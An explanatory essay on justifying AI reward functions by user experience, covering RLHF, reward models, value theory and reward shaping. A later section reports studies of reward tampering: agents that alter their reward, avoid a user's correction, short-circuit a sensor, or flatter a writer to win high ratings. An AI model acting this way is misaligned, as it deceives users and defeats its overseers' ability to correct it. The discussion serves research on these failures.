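# Can a reward function for an AI system be justified by the user experience it produces?

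## Reward functions and the kinds of value

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or output of an AI system during training. The training procedure adjusts the system so that outputs with higher numbers become more likely. In chess the rule is easy to write, because everyone agrees on what counts as a win. No one has a comparable rule for a chatbot, a news feed or a writing assistant, so developers often base the reward on how users react, such as how they rate an answer, which of two answers they pick, or whether they come back the next day.

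A developer may justify giving one answer a higher reward than another by saying that users have a better experience with it. This justification may not be enough on its own. Some philosophers of art have long made a similar claim, that a painting or a novel is good because of the experience it offers. Critics object that this explanation is circular, and that it implies anything else producing an equally valuable experience would be just as good. Applying these objections to reward functions requires care with terms, because "value" means different things in ethics and machine learning, and "intrinsic" has several meanings across the two fields.

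### The terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose a writer gives the finished draft of her novel to an AI assistant, asks for comments, reads the reply and rates it from 0 to 10. If the developer trains the assistant on ratings like hers, it is using reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by reward.

The *state* is the situation in which the system acts, as the designer chooses to describe it. Here it is the draft and the request. An *action* is anything the system can do in that state. The whole reply can count as one action, or each word or piece of a word can count separately. A *policy* maps states to actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability, and the assistant is the policy. The *reward* is a single number that follows the action. The reward function is the rule that determines these numbers, while the reward signal consists of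 the numbers the system actually receives, such as the 7 that the writer typed and the 4 from the next user. A reward has very little structure. The philosopher Aronowitz points out in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that it attaches only to a moment in time. Nobody could tell from the 7 alone whether the writer liked the remarks on her plot or the tone of the opening sentence.

Many tasks run over several steps, and then the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

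G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Aronowitz illustrates this framework with tic-tac-toe. The states are the boards, the actions are the squares open to the player of noughts, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If γ is 0.9 and the player wins on the third move from now, the return is 0.9², or 0.81.

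The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Reward and value can differ widely. In noughts and crosses, a player with two ways to complete a line has received no reward yet, but the value of the position is close to the maximum because the win is one move away. Van Roy (2025) makes the same point with chess in *Reward Learning*. A correct reward function assigns 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to everything else. The player protects her queen only because it helps her win, so the reward function should not include the queen, even though losing it lowers the value of the position.

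The return also depends on where the designer ends the episode. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a very short episode in which the system receives a prompt, produces a response, and collects one reward before the episode ends. The developers also added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The return for the comments on the novel is then, in effect, the score of the reply. If the writer follows the advice and finds three months later that it has ruined her ending, her disappointment comes after the episode has ended and cannot lower the return.

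### From choices to a reward model

No rule can score comments on a novel the way the rules of chess determine who wins. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. No one can look up which poem is better, as they could look up who is president of the United States, so developers use people's preferences as an indirect measure of what they want.

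Developers can collect people's preferences through ratings, in which a person scores each output, or pairwise comparison, in which a person picks the better of two outputs (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Pairwise comparison is among the simplest and most common methods. Either way, training needs more scores than people can supply by hand, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward function during training.

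For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The developers took a language model, removed its last layer and trained it to read a prompt with a response and output one number. They could then apply this model to another 31,000 prompts for which they had no human labels.

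To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person chooses A is

p(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. A one-point lead gives A odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and each further point multiplies the odds by e. The difference between two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds.

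Fitting uses this formula to infer scores from recorded choices. For each pair, the procedure uses the network's current scores to compute the probability of the choice the labeller made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gave A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the score of the chosen reply and lower the score of the other. The push on the scores is stronger when the network gave the choice a lower probability: 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if the labeller chose B. After many thousands of pairs, the scores reproduce the pattern of choices as closely as the network allows.

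The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% chance that people pick the higher-scored reply as scores of 2 and 1, or −8 and −9. The scale has no natural zero, so the InstructGPT developers had to set one by shifting all scores until the labellers' own sample answers averaged 0. A score of 2 therefore means only that people would tend to pick that reply over one with a score of 1, and both could be poor. The writer's ratings, by contrast, show how good she finds each set of comments as well as which she prefers. If she gives one set an 8 and another a 6, a developer who records only which set she rated higher loses the ratings themselves. This is one of several limits of pairwise choice.

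The 73% also doesn't identify its cause, which could be one person who wavers or a population in which roughly three in four people firmly prefer A. Disagreement between people was certainly part of the cause in the InstructGPT data, where the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons (the match with the example is a coincidence).

### Final value and intrinsic value

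None of this settles what makes a reply worth choosing. Comments on a draft are probably good because they help the writer revise, and revision is good because it makes for a better novel. Perhaps a better novel is good because people enjoy it, or perhaps it is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows a similar chain, from helping people to meeting their needs to their being pleased, and observes that it has to stop at something whose goodness does not come from something else. Whatever is at the end of the chain has *final value*, which means it is good for its own sake. The earlier links have *instrumental value*, which means they are good as means.

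The chess example fits this pattern because it gives a reward for the end and none for the means. The likeness is limited, though, because a designer can attach a reward to anything, and doing so does not make it an end worth having.

Philosophers have often used "intrinsic value" to mean final value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this treats two questions as one. The first is whether a thing is good as an end or as a means. The second is where its goodness comes from. A thing has *intrinsic* value in itself, while its *extrinsic* value depends on something outside it. If these questions are separate, a thing could be good as an end and still get its goodness from something outside it.

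Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, use a dress that belonged to Princess Diana to argue that a thing can be valuable for its own sake without being intrinsically valuable. They call a value intrinsic when it depends only on a thing's internal properties, which include its relations to its own parts, such as a car's having four seats. Diana's ownership is not an internal property of the dress, and admirers would not treasure a perfect replica in the same way. Yet they do seem to treasure the original for its own sake. One could object that they want it only as a means to feeling some connection with her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concede that a wish for connection may explain how the attitude arose, but deny that this makes the attitude itself instrumental. They compare the dress to a wilderness that no human has touched, which we might go on valuing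 even if none of us could ever visit it. Shelly Kagan gives a similar example, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation.

Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that these cases fail on the terms of the people who use them. The pen is supposed to have final value because it was once a useful instrument, but it was useful because what it brought about was valuable. Its value therefore depends on the value of something else, and on the usual accounts such value is not final. The same applies to the dress, which would lose its appeal if Diana had been a villain. Tucker classes all such objects as having sentimental value. His argument assumes that value which depends on the value of another thing is never final. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had described this dependence but held that the importance of one thing can give final value to another. Even if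 Tucker is right about the examples, the two questions remain distinct, and he says he is targeting the familiar cases, not every argument for the position.

Korsgaard objected that merging the two distinctions forces us to treat anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant as a mere means to pleasure. If the assistant's comments on the novel are good only when the writer has a rewarding experience in reading them, then on the merged view they are good only as a means to that experience. If we keep the distinctions separate, the comments could instead be good as an end, on condition that someone has that experience of them. A defender of experience-based reward has to decide which of these two claims she is making.

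Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also found an ambiguity in Korsgaard's use of the word "source" for where a thing's value comes from. It may refer to the features that make the thing good, or to whatever makes those features count. They compare this to a legal move in chess. The position on the board makes the move legal, and the conventions of the game explain why the position has this effect, but the conventions are not a feature of the board. Similarly, a person's preferences might give a thing its value without being among the features that make it good. Suppose the writer prizes one comment because it caught that her narrator is 34 in the second chapter and 31 in the ninth. Her liking it may help explain why such catches matter, at least on a theory that traces all value to preference. But if someone asks her what was good about the comment, she will mention the narrator's age, and it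 would be odd to answer that she liked it.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also argue that the state in which the dress exists is valuable because the dress is. Some philosophers hold the reverse, that only states of affairs can have final value and the value of the dress is really the value of that state. A reward function assigns numbers to states or outputs without representing why they have value, so two designers could agree on every number and still disagree completely about the reason.

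### "Value" and "intrinsic" in machine learning

Lambert warns that "value" has two meanings in the technical literature. In reinforcement learning it is a numerical estimate of future reward, and in discussions of AI alignment it is a moral or ethical principle. Both appear in papers on training from human feedback, sometimes without notice. A high value in the first sense is a forecast of high reward, so it is evidence of a good outcome only to the extent that the reward function is good.

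"Intrinsic reward" is easier to misread. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when someone does a thing because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, rather than for pay or praise. Machine learning researchers borrowed the phrase for a curiosity bonus, an extra number that an agent receives for exploring, for instance when it reaches a situation that is new to it or that it predicted badly. The idea is unsettled even within the field, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues call its computational meaning "a murky and controversial subject" in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The bonus has little to do with intrinsic value, because designers usually add it to encourage exploration that helps the agent find other rewards later, which makes the novelty a means. Aronowitz uses similar words in a different sense. She contrasts the "intrinsic reward of outcomes" with the instrumental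 expected value of actions, and her phrase is close to what Korsgaard calls final value.

### The signal and the standard

Singh and colleagues treat the reward function as a choice that can be good or bad. In their evolutionary view, a reward function is good if it leads to evolutionary success across a range of environments. They do not measure success by the reward itself, so an animal that collected a lot of reward but left no offspring would have had a bad reward function.

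Developers of language models make the same distinction, often without naming it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness could conflict, for example when a user asks for something harmful. The developers prioritised helpfulness to the user in training, but in the final evaluations they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), uses almost the same phrase in a warning. Its models learned from the judgements of hired labellers, and the same pool of labellers then judged the results. A good result in such a test shows that the training fitted those judgements, but not that the judgements reflect what the developers care about.

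Both the use of a *signal* in training and the *standard* by which outputs count as good may therefore need justification. Van Roy makes a closely related distinction between the "true" reward, which would express what people want for its own sake, and the proxy reward that stands in for it. In practice, it is hard to check outputs against the standard directly. The final evaluations of InstructGPT also relied largely on labellers, with different instructions, along with some tests of truthfulness, so the developers checked one signal mostly against others.

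To defend a signal, a developer only has to show that it works. The developer of the writing assistant might believe that good comments are accurate and useful, however the writer feels when she reads them, and still train on her ratings because they are cheap to collect and tend to be higher when the comments are better. The ratings then serve as evidence of quality. A defence of the standard has to say what makes the comments good. Korsgaard, in the 1996 reprint of her essay, notes that we call a thing good of its kind when it has the virtues appropriate to that kind. For comments on a draft, these would presumably include a careful reading of the text and sound judgement about what is wrong with it. Someone who justifies the reward by the user's experience alone must either deny that these are virtues in their own right or explain why they are virtues by the experiences they lead to.

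Conversely, a developer may hold that the writer's experience is all that matters and still distrust her rating. She gives it a minute after reading, perhaps generously, while the experience that matters may unfold over weeks of rewriting. Using a hired labeller instead creates a different problem. The InstructGPT developers acknowledged that a labeller who has only the prompt to go on can mistake what the user wanted. Evidence that ratings mislead therefore does not refute the view that experience is the standard, and good results from training on ratings do not confirm it.

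## Reward as target, as training tool and as evidence

Whether a developer can justify a reward by the user's experience depends partly on what she takes the reward signal to be. She might see it as the target, so that the assistant succeeds exactly to the extent that it collects reward. She might see it only as a tool for producing good behaviour, or as evidence of something else she cares about. Researchers have argued for each view, and the 7 that the writer typed needs a different defence under each.

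### Reward as the target

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If he is right, a developer can in principle express anything a person wants from an assistant as a reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined this claim with two characters. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is an agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice has to settle what the task is before she can ask whether any reward function conveys it to Bob. Abel and colleagues considered only *Markov* reward functions, which depend only on the latest step, and proved that some tasks have no Markov reward function that conveys them.

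One of their counterexamples is easy to dismiss. Alice wants Bob to behave in a certain way in a state he never reaches, and no reward can favour that behaviour because nothing he would do there affects his return. The other is more serious, and a version of it arises in copy-editing. Suppose an assistant edits a story in two chapters, and the author accepts British or American spelling as long as the chapters match. The reward function scores each chapter by itself. British spelling scores b₁ in the first chapter and b₂ in the second, and American spelling scores a₁ and a₂. The two consistent versions score b₁ + b₂ and a₁ + a₂, while the two inconsistent ones score b₁ + a₂ and a₁ + b₂. Both pairs have the same total, so no choice of numbers can make both consistent versions score higher than both inconsistent ones. For example, if each consistent version scores 10, the inconsistent versions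 total 20, so at least one of them scores 10 or more.

Abel and colleagues also measured how often this kind of failure occurs. In small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and looked for a reward function that made exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such function. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Other ways of specifying a task also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that *reward machines*, which add a small memory to the reward rule, can express an ordering like the one in the spelling example. It also finds orderings that Markov reward can express and some rival methods cannot.

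Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice by von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
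- *Transitivity*: her preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Independence*: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.

With these four conditions, every history has a utility, and one can define the reward for a step as the utility it adds. That reward may depend on the whole history, though. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. If we put the same step t in front of two histories, the strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it must not change in any other way. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only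 if there is a utility u, a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where h is the rest of the history.

The spelling example violates the fifth condition because the author prefers a British second chapter after a British first chapter and an American second chapter after an American one, and multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also mentions a remedy from later work by Abel's group, which is to enlarge the state. If the state at the second chapter includes the spelling of the first, the reward function can reward matching spellings.

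Even this does not work for some preferences. Suppose a developer wants to maximise enjoyment while keeping average accuracy at or above zero. A flattering reply scores 1 for enjoyment and −1 for accuracy, and a candid reply scores 0 and 1. Flattering half the time averages 0.5 for enjoyment and 0 for accuracy, while flattering all the time averages 1 and −1. She prefers the first policy because the second breaks her accuracy limit. Now mix each policy half and half with always being candid. The first mixture averages 0.25 and 0.5, and the second averages 0.5 and 0. Both meet the limit and the second has more enjoyment, so her preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example with these numbers to show that a goal with such a constraint does not always fit their account of goals. A developer with this aim has to state how much accuracy she would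 trade for a given gain in enjoyment, or give up the idea that one reward captures what she wants.

Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on whether one regards the conditions as requirements of reason. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among three "dogmas" that they think the field should re-examine. Even where it holds, it does little to justify a reward function, because the theorem only derives the reward from preferences. If a developer's preferences meet the conditions, some reward function expresses them, whether she cares only about how users feel or only about how many commas the assistant uses. Under the target account, defending the reward therefore means defending the preferences behind it.

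### Reward as a training tool

Abel and colleagues credit Sorg with the observation that reward does two jobs. It can define the task, and it can leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task efficiently. In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto turned the second job into a search problem. The designer has her own measure of success, F, which scores the agent's whole history h. For each candidate reward function R, she lets the agent learn from R across a range of environments and records its average success. The *optimal reward* is the candidate with the best result:

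R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)] when the agent learns from R.

Under this definition, R* can differ from F. An agent with unlimited ability to plan and learn would do as well with F as with any other reward, but a limited agent may do better by the designer's measure if trained on a different reward.

For example, an assistant might work on a paragraph that can be *rough*, *revised* or *submitted*. Submitting it rough earns 6, and submitting it revised earns 10. Revising it or undoing a revision earns 0. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, revising and then submitting has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 6 for submitting at once. However, an assistant that compares only the next reward submits the rough paragraph, because submitting earns 6 and revising earns 0.

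Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 a way to help such an agent without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state is. For every move from s to a next state s′, she adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward, where a is the action. (The letter F is the usual one for this bonus, and has nothing to do with the measure of success above.) Let the potentials be 2 for rough, 8 for revised and 0 for submitted.

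| Move | Original reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough to submitted | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Rough to revised | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Revised to submitted | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Revised to rough (undo) | 0 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

The short-sighted assistant now revises first, because revising earns 5.2 and submitting earns 4. It then submits, because submitting earns 2 and revising again earns −6.2. By the original measure it earns 9 instead of 6. A far-sighted assistant behaves as it did before, because the returns from both of its options fall by 2. Revising first now returns 5.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 7, and submitting at once returns 4.

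The 2 is the potential of the starting state. Along the longer route, the bonuses add up to (0.9 × 8 − 2) + 0.9 × (0 − 8). The terms containing 8 cancel, leaving −2. The same happens on a route of any length, so every policy loses the same amount and their order doesn't change, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

Without the matching deductions, the bonus could encourage an assistant to undo and repeat its work. If the developer gave a bonus of 5.2 for every revision, revising once and submitting would return 5.2 + 9 = 14.2, while revising, undoing the work and revising again forever would return about 27.4. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a textbook example of this fault, in which a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to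 dump the dirt and clean it up again. Potential-based bonuses remove the incentive because their discounted sum is the same constant for every policy. Single steps around a loop may still carry positive bonuses, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

*Robusta* (2021) restates the converse of the theorem. If a bonus does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting an arbitrary bonus into potential-based form, and a 2022 result showing that the conversion can change the best policy.

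These two reward functions show why one reward signal can be substituted for another without harm. The designer who wants good paragraphs has no reason to prefer returns of 9 and 6 to returns of 7 and 4 if training produces the same policy. She may well choose the second set because the agent learns from it faster. If a developer could replace the writer's ratings with another signal and get an assistant that behaves the same way wherever people use it, the writer would lose nothing and would no longer have to rate. Replacing one set of comments with another can affect her, because she reads the comments and never sees the reward.

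The new rewards are also a poor guide to what the designer values. The revision earns 5.2 and the finished product just 2, though she wants revision only for the sake of the product. Anyone who inferred her aims from these numbers would mistake a means for an end, a confusion that *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) finds in much work on learning human values.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, took the tool account further in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that we should not assume a trained system pursues reward. In common training methods, the reward determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever computation led to the action. An assistant that earned high ratings for catching inconsistencies may come to tend to catch them without having any representation of ratings. Turner's argument leaves open that some systems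 do learn to seek reward. *Reward Function Design* describes a related gap in systems that plan ahead. They typically judge a plan by a learned value function, which training brings closer to the reward function but which can differ from it in unfamiliar situations.

If reward is a tool, a developer justifies it by its results, and user experience has no special standing among the possible tools. But Turner argues that even a perfectly chosen reward does not guarantee that the system will pursue what the reward was meant to encourage.

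### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May 2026, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx defends a different account. He asks what corresponds to a reward function in human and animal minds. The answer has to meet two conflicting demands. Because reward drives learning, it must be simple enough for an innate signal to carry. It must also be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve.

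If reward is the innate signal from food, sex or injury, it can guide learning from the start. But then love and science are only means to more of that signal, and the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, this problem doesn't arise, but people acquire such goals by learning, which already requires a target. De Font-Reaulx therefore separates the signal from the target, treating reward signals as evidence of a quantity called *basic value*, which the agent tries to obtain.

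On the evidential view, a reward signal updates an estimate of value, but the estimate is not about the signal itself. Similarly, when someone looks at a tree, signals from her retina update her estimate of how far away it is, but that estimate is not about her retina.

The usual model of the updating is *temporal-difference learning*, in which an agent revises its estimate for one state in light of what it finds in the next. De Font-Reaulx gives it in a simplified form:

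δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + δ

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current state, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The error δ is the difference between what the agent found and what it expected. In the talk's example, a mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese worth a reward of 1. If all its estimates start at 0, δ is 1 and the sound acquires a value of 1. The next time, the mouse expects the cheese, so δ is 0 and the estimate does not change. Standard versions discount V(s′) by γ and move the estimate only part of the way toward its target at each step.

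In ordinary reinforcement learning, r both corrects the estimate and is the thing the estimate predicts. De Font-Reaulx keeps the first role and reassigns the second. A hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each step. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ, and it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old belief in θ.

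It then estimates the value of a state by averaging over the possible values of θ, weighted by the probability it now assigns to each. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observation and the basic value are the same number.

An agent need not carry out this calculation to benefit from the evidence. It can feed o into the temporal-difference rule in place of r, and with a separate estimate for each state the estimates still converge on the right values if the signal is unbiased:

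E[o | s, a, s′, θ*] = u_θ*(s, a, s′),

where θ* is the true parameter. Individual signals can be wrong as long as the errors average out.

De Font-Reaulx proposes this as an account of minds, but the same mathematics applies to ratings. Suppose candid comments are worth 6 to the writer and empty praise is worth 3. If she rates candid comments 4, 8, 5 and 7 on different days, the errors cancel out and the average is 6. If she adds 2 points to everything out of politeness, the estimates are wrong, but candid comments still rank higher, at 8 against 5. If she adds 5 points to praise alone, praise averages 8 and candid comments 6, and more ratings will only make the assistant more confident in the wrong ranking. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. The agent's estimates do not converge on the truth because the signal is systematically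 misleading.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a two-player game with a similar hidden parameter, θ. A human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on θ, but only the human knows θ. The robot learns about θ from what the human does. In their example, the two make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

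Suppose θ is 0.51. If the human does what is best in her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely and assumed she was choosing this way would conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 in her own turn, but a robot that interprets this as a sign that θ is near 0.5 makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is her best move because the robot uses her action only as evidence about θ, and this action is more informative.

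The hidden quantity in this game is what the human wants, while for de Font-Reaulx it is what the agent's own mind aims at. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that a robot should not adopt human wants as its own. For example, it should learn that people want coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

Developers who fit a reward model already treat choices as evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes each piece of human feedback as an observation about the reward and gives a rule for updating on it. With two options and the standard scale, the rule uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, studied the special case in which a reward-driven update is exactly a Bayesian update, and found that it determines the relative incentives within a context but not the absolute rewards. Pairwise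 choice has a similar limit. Once the reward model is finished, however, developers usually stop treating its prediction as an estimate and train the policy to maximise it.

The mathematics in de Font-Reaulx's view does not specify what θ stands for. In the talk, basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in a certain way. An imaginary man named Kurt, who optimises for holiness, has a basic value even if nothing is holy. A developer who calls ratings evidence still has to say what they are evidence of, which could be the writer's experience, the accuracy of the comments, or how good her novel becomes.

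### Whether an agent would manufacture its own evidence

An agent that maximises the reward signal itself may do best by interfering with it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a grid in which the agent should collect diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the mistake, and it can also step on tiles that change what is rewarded. An ordinary agent does best by using the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collecting both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward goes to the user as soon as it can.

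De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion that we can discount once we know its source. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose an assistant thinks its comments are as likely to help a writer as not, and believes that she gives a 10 with probability 0.8 if they help and 0.2 if they do not. A genuine 10 raises the probability that they help from 0.5 to 0.8. If the assistant typed the 10 itself, the number would have appeared whether or not the comments helped, so the probability stays at 0.5. Typing the 10 also does nothing for the writer, and the assistant may have lost the chance to get a real rating from her.

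This reasoning applies only to an agent that knows where its evidence came from, and an agent that runs only the temporal-difference rule does not. If it happens to find a way to produce a reward of 10, δ is positive and its estimate for the preceding state goes up, whatever we say the reward is evidence of. A developer therefore cannot prevent an assistant from tampering by calling its ratings evidence while training it as before. De Font-Reaulx claims only that a *rational* evidentialist agent would not tamper.

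A rational agent can still have a bad model. Suppose the writer gives praise a 10 whether it helps or not, but the assistant's model doesn't allow for this and still uses the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. After one 10, the assistant puts the probability that praise helps at 0.8, and after three, at more than 0.98. It concludes, without trying to forge any evidence, that praise is good for the writer, and it keeps praising her. She gets the same flattery she would get from an assistant that was chasing ratings.

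The agent cannot easily discover the mistake either. Everitt and colleagues point out that it never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from its data how that reward and the feedback are related. The designer has to supply this part of the model. A common choice is to assume people act more or less rationally, but this does not cover feedback the agent has corrupted. Even with a good model, the agent has an incentive to seek more information, and it might do so in ways nobody wants, such as interrogating the user.

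*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of each state from the observed reward, which may be corrupt. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper compares an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses it only as evidence of true reward. Both can do almost as badly as possible, even when the environment is easy to navigate and at most two states are corrupt.

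With ten states that might be corrupt, the evidential agent visits every state and settles on the one it believes is best. It would have seen exactly the same rewards in another possible world, where the state it chose is really worth 0.1 and a state that looked poor is worth 1. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so in the second it loses 0.9 at every step, forever. More observation doesn't help, because the agent only learns about a state's reward while it is in that state.

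Everitt and colleagues propose letting the AI system learn about a state from reports made in other states, which they call *decoupled* feedback. If at most q states give corrupt reports, a majority vote among more than 2q reports from different states gives the right answer, and a single report from a state known to be safe is enough. For comments on a novel, this might mean asking people who have read the comments but are not the ones being praised. Three judges would be enough if at most one were corrupt. But the proof assumes that most reports are sound, so the vote would not correct a bias that nearly all readers share. Everitt and colleagues say that misjudgements by human evaluators probably call for different assumptions than faulty sensors do.

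In another case, a better model does not help, because what looks like tampering would produce what the developer wants. The 2019 paper mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to generate more "likes". Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering if the intended task is to serve useful content. If the intended task were to put users in a mood to click "like", the same algorithm would be performing as intended, and the likes would be accurate evidence of its success.

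## The case for justifying a reward by the user's experience

A developer might say that an assistant has done its job when its users have had a good experience with it. On this view the writer's rating is more than a convenient training signal, because it measures the very thing the assistant is for. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An assistant's outputs matter for what they do for users.
2. What they do for users consists in experiences.
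3. Users' reactions measure those experiences.
4. So a reward that tracks the reactions is justified.

For experience *alone* to justify the reward, the first two steps must be that outputs matter only for what they do for users, and that what they do for users consists only in experiences. If "only" is weakened to "partly", users' reactions become one consideration among several, and few people would object.

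### From outputs to experiences to ratings

The claim that outputs matter only for what they do for users seems plausible for an assistant that comments on drafts, because comments that help no writer have no obvious point. A developer may also think that the writer should decide what she gets from the assistant, and that a reward based on her reactions respects this. But if she wants a better novel, respecting her wishes means improving the novel whether or not she enjoys the process.

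The output can also affect other people. Suppose the writer bases one character on her sister, and the assistant suggests making the character more vivid by adding the sister's real medical history. The writer loves the idea and gives it a 9, but her sister feels humiliated when the book is published. Someone who justifies rewards by experience could count everyone's experiences, but the developer can't learn about the sister's experience from the writer's rating.

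One reason to think that everything an assistant does for a user consists in experiences is that a benefit nobody ever feels can seem like no benefit at all. Good comments on a novel lead to revision and then to a better novel, and this process seems to end in someone's enjoyment. If correct and incorrect comments left everybody feeling the same, now and later, one could fairly ask whom the correct ones had helped.

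Computer code is a good counterexample. Suppose the assistant writes a script to back up the novel every night, but a fault makes it save only empty files. The writer's disk never fails and she never opens the copies. Her experience is the same as with a working script, yet nearly anyone would prefer the working one. A defender can answer that the working script is better because of the experience it would have given her if the disk had failed. That is reasonable, but she cannot rate an experience she never had.

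A medical diagnosis raises a different difficulty. A man describes a mole, and the assistant correctly tells him that it may be cancer and that he should see a doctor. He has a terrible evening that reassurance would have made pleasant, but the correct answer probably leads to better experiences over ten years, because doctors can treat any cancer early. If no treatment existed and he would have no symptoms for several years, false reassurance might give him the better experience overall, yet many people would still want the truth. Someone who thinks only experience counts has to say that these people are mistaken, or that they want the truth for the sake of another experience, such as saying a proper goodbye.

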